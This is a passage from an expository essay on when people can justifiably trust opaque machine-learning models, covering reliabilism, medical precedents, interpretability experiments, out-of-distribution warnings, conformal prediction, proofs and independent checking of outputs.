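A readable model also needn't be an abstract model in the full sense. The three rules summarize a pattern in past arrests. If the police started arresting people for offences they used to ignore, the rules would probably become less accurate, as COMPAS would. But people who can read the rules can see that they depend on past crimes, so they have a better chance of anticipating the problem.

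### Trusting a process without reading it

If an espresso machine has made good coffee for a year, its owner can reasonably expect another good cup tomorrow without knowing how it works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses this example to explain reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations. No one can check every step of a large simulation, but they argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable.

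Researchers accept several reasons for calling a simulation reliable, and past success is only one of them. They can also verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate its results against measurements, check whether differently built models give the same result, and draw on expert knowledge. Some of this evidence is harder to get for deep networks. A weather simulation starts from equations, so programmers can check whether it solves them, but a network usually has no such equations to solve.

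Goldman's example also depends on conditions staying similar. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. The owner of the espresso machine knows that changing the cups won't affect the coffee and that running out of water will, but a network's users often don't know which changes are harmless.

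In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a case in which a network's good score isn't enough to justify believing its answers. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained it again with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's answer would justify believing that a person is a criminal. In his view, facial features alone can't justify that belief, however accurately a network sorts the photographs.

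This conclusion is sensible, but it brings scientific knowledge back into the argument, because Durán counts the use of established theories among the signs that an algorithm is reliable. His theory doesn't require the network to contain an abstract model, but it often requires people to know something general about the subject. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) similarly considers how the scientific work around an opaque algorithm can reduce or increase concern about it. Conversely, if a network contained Newton's law but nobody had found it there, its users would have no more reason to trust it with a heavier star than if it contained Kepler's.

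Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that reliabilism doesn't establish the range of cases in which a model is reliable. Their example is a network that replaced some of the physical processes in a climate model and failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in training. They also describe the stricter view of philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, who think trust in a simulation should rest on established theory and good engineering as well as empirical evidence.

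People can sometimes rely on broad coverage instead of an abstract model, as with the protein-folding network AlphaFold 2. Buijsman and Durán cite researchers who attribute its success to an essentially complete library of structures for single protein domains, the units into which proteins fold. A new single-domain protein is therefore unlikely to differ much from every known one, which is a good reason to expect an accurate prediction even if the network hasn't learned the physics of folding. But AlphaFold 2 can also accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain that, in nature, would never exist on its own or without heme, the iron-containing part of the molecule. A user has to know about heme to understand what the prediction means.

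Reliabilism is also difficult to apply when a doctor and a network disagree. Suppose that in a test of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, the network is right 95 times and the doctor 90 times, and they are never both wrong. They disagree about 15 patients, and the network is right about 10 of them. Always following the network, as the more reliable of the two, is better on average. But if the doctor notices that a new patient is unlike those in the test, the figure of 10 out of 15 may not apply. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that reliabilism can't yet resolve such disagreements.

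### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for decades, and researchers still can't fully explain its effect. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that doctors shouldn't reject a network just because it is opaque. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the relevant causes much more completely. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, and it presents London's argument as the best objection to its position.

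However, a clinical trial, like any other test, doesn't establish what happens in cases unlike those tested. If none of 3,000 adults in a trial has a serious side effect, the rate is probably below 0.1 per cent for similar adults, but it could be higher for children or pregnant women. London's critics add that drug trial results carry over to new patients better than network test results do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that distribution shift can severely reduce a network's accuracy even in another hospital in the same city.

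A plausible reason for this difference is that a pill contains the same substance in every hospital and most people's bodies process it in similar ways, while a medical image also depends on the scanner, its operators and how the hospital selects patients. Doctors who don't know exactly how a drug works usually still know that kidney disease or another medicine might change its effect. This rough model of what could go wrong helps them decide which patients the trial results apply to.

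*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects that a network is more like an X-ray machine than a drug, and that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because someone has to control the ways it can fail. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes a position closer to London's. It accepts that an explanation helps people predict the conditions in which something will work, but holds that evidence of benefit is what justifies using it, just as people judge a carpenter's work without first asking how a hammer works.

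Relying on a mechanism can also be dangerous if the mechanism is wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

Even a very successful theory can fail outside the range in which people have tested it. As Scorzato points out, scientists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before discovering that the laws don't always hold. Mercury's elliptical orbit, for example, turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). An astronomer could not have predicted this error from Newton's formula alone.

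Physicists could define the limits of Newton's law only after Einstein had replaced it. For a body at distance r from a mass M, the law works well if the body moves much more slowly than light and

GM/(c²r)

is much smaller than 1, where c is the speed of light. At Mercury's distance from the Sun this quantity is about 0.000000026, which explains why the error was so small. At the surface of a neutron star it is around 0.2, and Newton's law is badly wrong. So people can tell from an abstract model where it should fail for known reasons, but not where it will fail for reasons nobody has discovered. This is still much more than they can usually tell from a network's test score.

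### Whether people catch errors when they can see the workings

The argument so far has assumed that people who can read a model will notice its limitations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula that a computer had fitted to past sales. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw all eight facts and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

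The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers included this strange apartment to see whether people would notice that the prediction was much too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely for ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, gave nearly the same results.

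The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the predictions. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms in the first two experiments. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a message saying the apartment was unusual. Without the message, people who could see the formula again corrected its mistakes less. People who saw the message corrected the mistakes more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for them.

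These results concern members of the public using a very simple formula for a single task, so experts who examine a network might behave differently. Reading the formula did help the researchers, who saw how heavily it weighted bathrooms and so knew what kind of apartment would expose the error. A readable model may therefore help people who look for its weaknesses in advance more than people who judge one case after another. Language models that write out their reasons make judging individual cases harder in another way, because the stated reasons may leave out what determined the answer.

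### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

In the fourth experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. A network's users need a way to find such cases automatically. In *Clueless AI*, Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) propose that a program report whenever an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, so that a person can review the decision. They compare this to a nurse who refers a patient with unfamiliar symptoms to a doctor. They also drafted a clause for the European Union's AI Act that would require such reports.

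The convex hull can reveal unusual combinations that checking each value separately would miss. Suppose a bank's training data contain three applicants: one aged 25 with 10 years of education, one aged 60 with 10 years, and one aged 60 with 20. A new applicant is 30 and has 18 years of education. Both values are within the ranges in the data, but the hull is a triangle that reaches only about 11.4 years of education at age 30, so the bank would get a warning.

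Balestriero and colleagues found that nearly every new case is outside the convex hull of the training data when there are more than about 100 dimensions. Cao and Yousefzadeh reply that many datasets have fewer dimensions, and that being outside the hull can matter even if it is common. They are right about loan applications with a dozen entries, but a warning that a case is outside the hull would still be useless for photographs, because nearly every new photograph would trigger it.

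*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a patient who is older than everyone in the training data. A warning that the patient is outside the training range is useful, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Predictions can also be wrong without a warning. For example, a network that predicts a planet's period from its distance alone would get the period wrong for a planet orbiting a heavier star, and no test of its inputs could detect the change because the star's mass isn't one of them.

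Some developers train a second network to recognize unfamiliar cases. Scorzato objects that users then have to rely on two networks whose assumptions they don't know.

### Margins of error

Many networks that sort inputs into categories also output a probability for each category, but these probabilities can be misleading far from the training data. When there are two categories, the network usually calculates a score for each and converts the difference d between them into a probability:

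p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

If the network's scores for two categories differ by 1, it gives the favoured category a probability of 73 per cent. If they differ by 10, the probability is 99.995 per cent. Far from the training data, the scores of a ReLU network change linearly, so the difference between them usually keeps growing. The network can therefore become almost certain about an input that is nothing like its training examples.

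Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This can fail if all the networks learned from data with the same gap. For example, the five networks trained without strong cyclones all made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee.

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error with a proven guarantee, and it works for any network. Suppose a developer has a network that forecasts temperature, and records of 999 past days that it was not trained on. The developer measures the network's error for each day, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, say 2 degrees, as the margin either side of every new forecast. If a new day comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of all 1,000 errors. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that its error is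 among the first 950 and the true temperature is within the margin.

This guarantee holds on average over all days. If 5 per cent of days are exceptionally hot, the margin could miss the true temperature on every one of them and still include it on 95 per cent of days overall. That is a serious limitation for weather forecasts, since several learned models have had unusually large errors on record-breaking days.

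Distribution shift weakens the guarantee just as it weakens a track record. If 5 per cent of the days in use are of a new kind, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95 to about 90 per cent, and if all of them are new, nothing is guaranteed. Statisticians can partly correct for a known change in how often each kind of day occurs by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common, but they can't do this for a kind that is missing from their data.

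Bayesian methods start with assumptions about which weights are plausible and update them as data come in. With enough data, the starting assumptions often stop mattering. Scorzato points out that the standard theorems behind this don't apply when a model's parameters are about as numerous as its training examples or more so, which is often true of deep networks. The resulting margins of error therefore depend on assumptions that nobody has tested.

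### Proofs and independent checks

A proof can cover every input within a stated range, so it remains valid if some of those inputs become more common. For example, the two-unit network that imitated x² has a proven limit on its error for every x between 0 and 1. That limit still holds if users switch from mostly small values to mostly large ones within that range, but it doesn't hold at x = 3.

Proving that a network's answers are correct requires a mathematical definition of the correct answer. This is easy for x² or for the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write a formula for whether a mole is malignant. For image networks, researchers usually prove something narrower, such as that slightly changing the brightness of a particular picture doesn't change the network's answer, which could still be wrong. Proving broader claims about the behaviour of large networks remains very difficult.

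People can sometimes check a network's output instead of trusting the network. Scorzato notes that many of the most successful uses of deep networks work this way, including the search for new drugs and materials. For example, a system called BenevolentAI suggested that baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, might help patients with Covid-19. Doctors could then test the drug in clinical trials, whose results didn't depend on how the system had picked the drug.

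An independent check is much less useful when there is no time for it, as when a network controls a machine from moment to moment. Checking a network's suggestions also doesn't reveal what it missed. Trials can show whether each suggested drug works, but not how many effective drugs the network overlooked.
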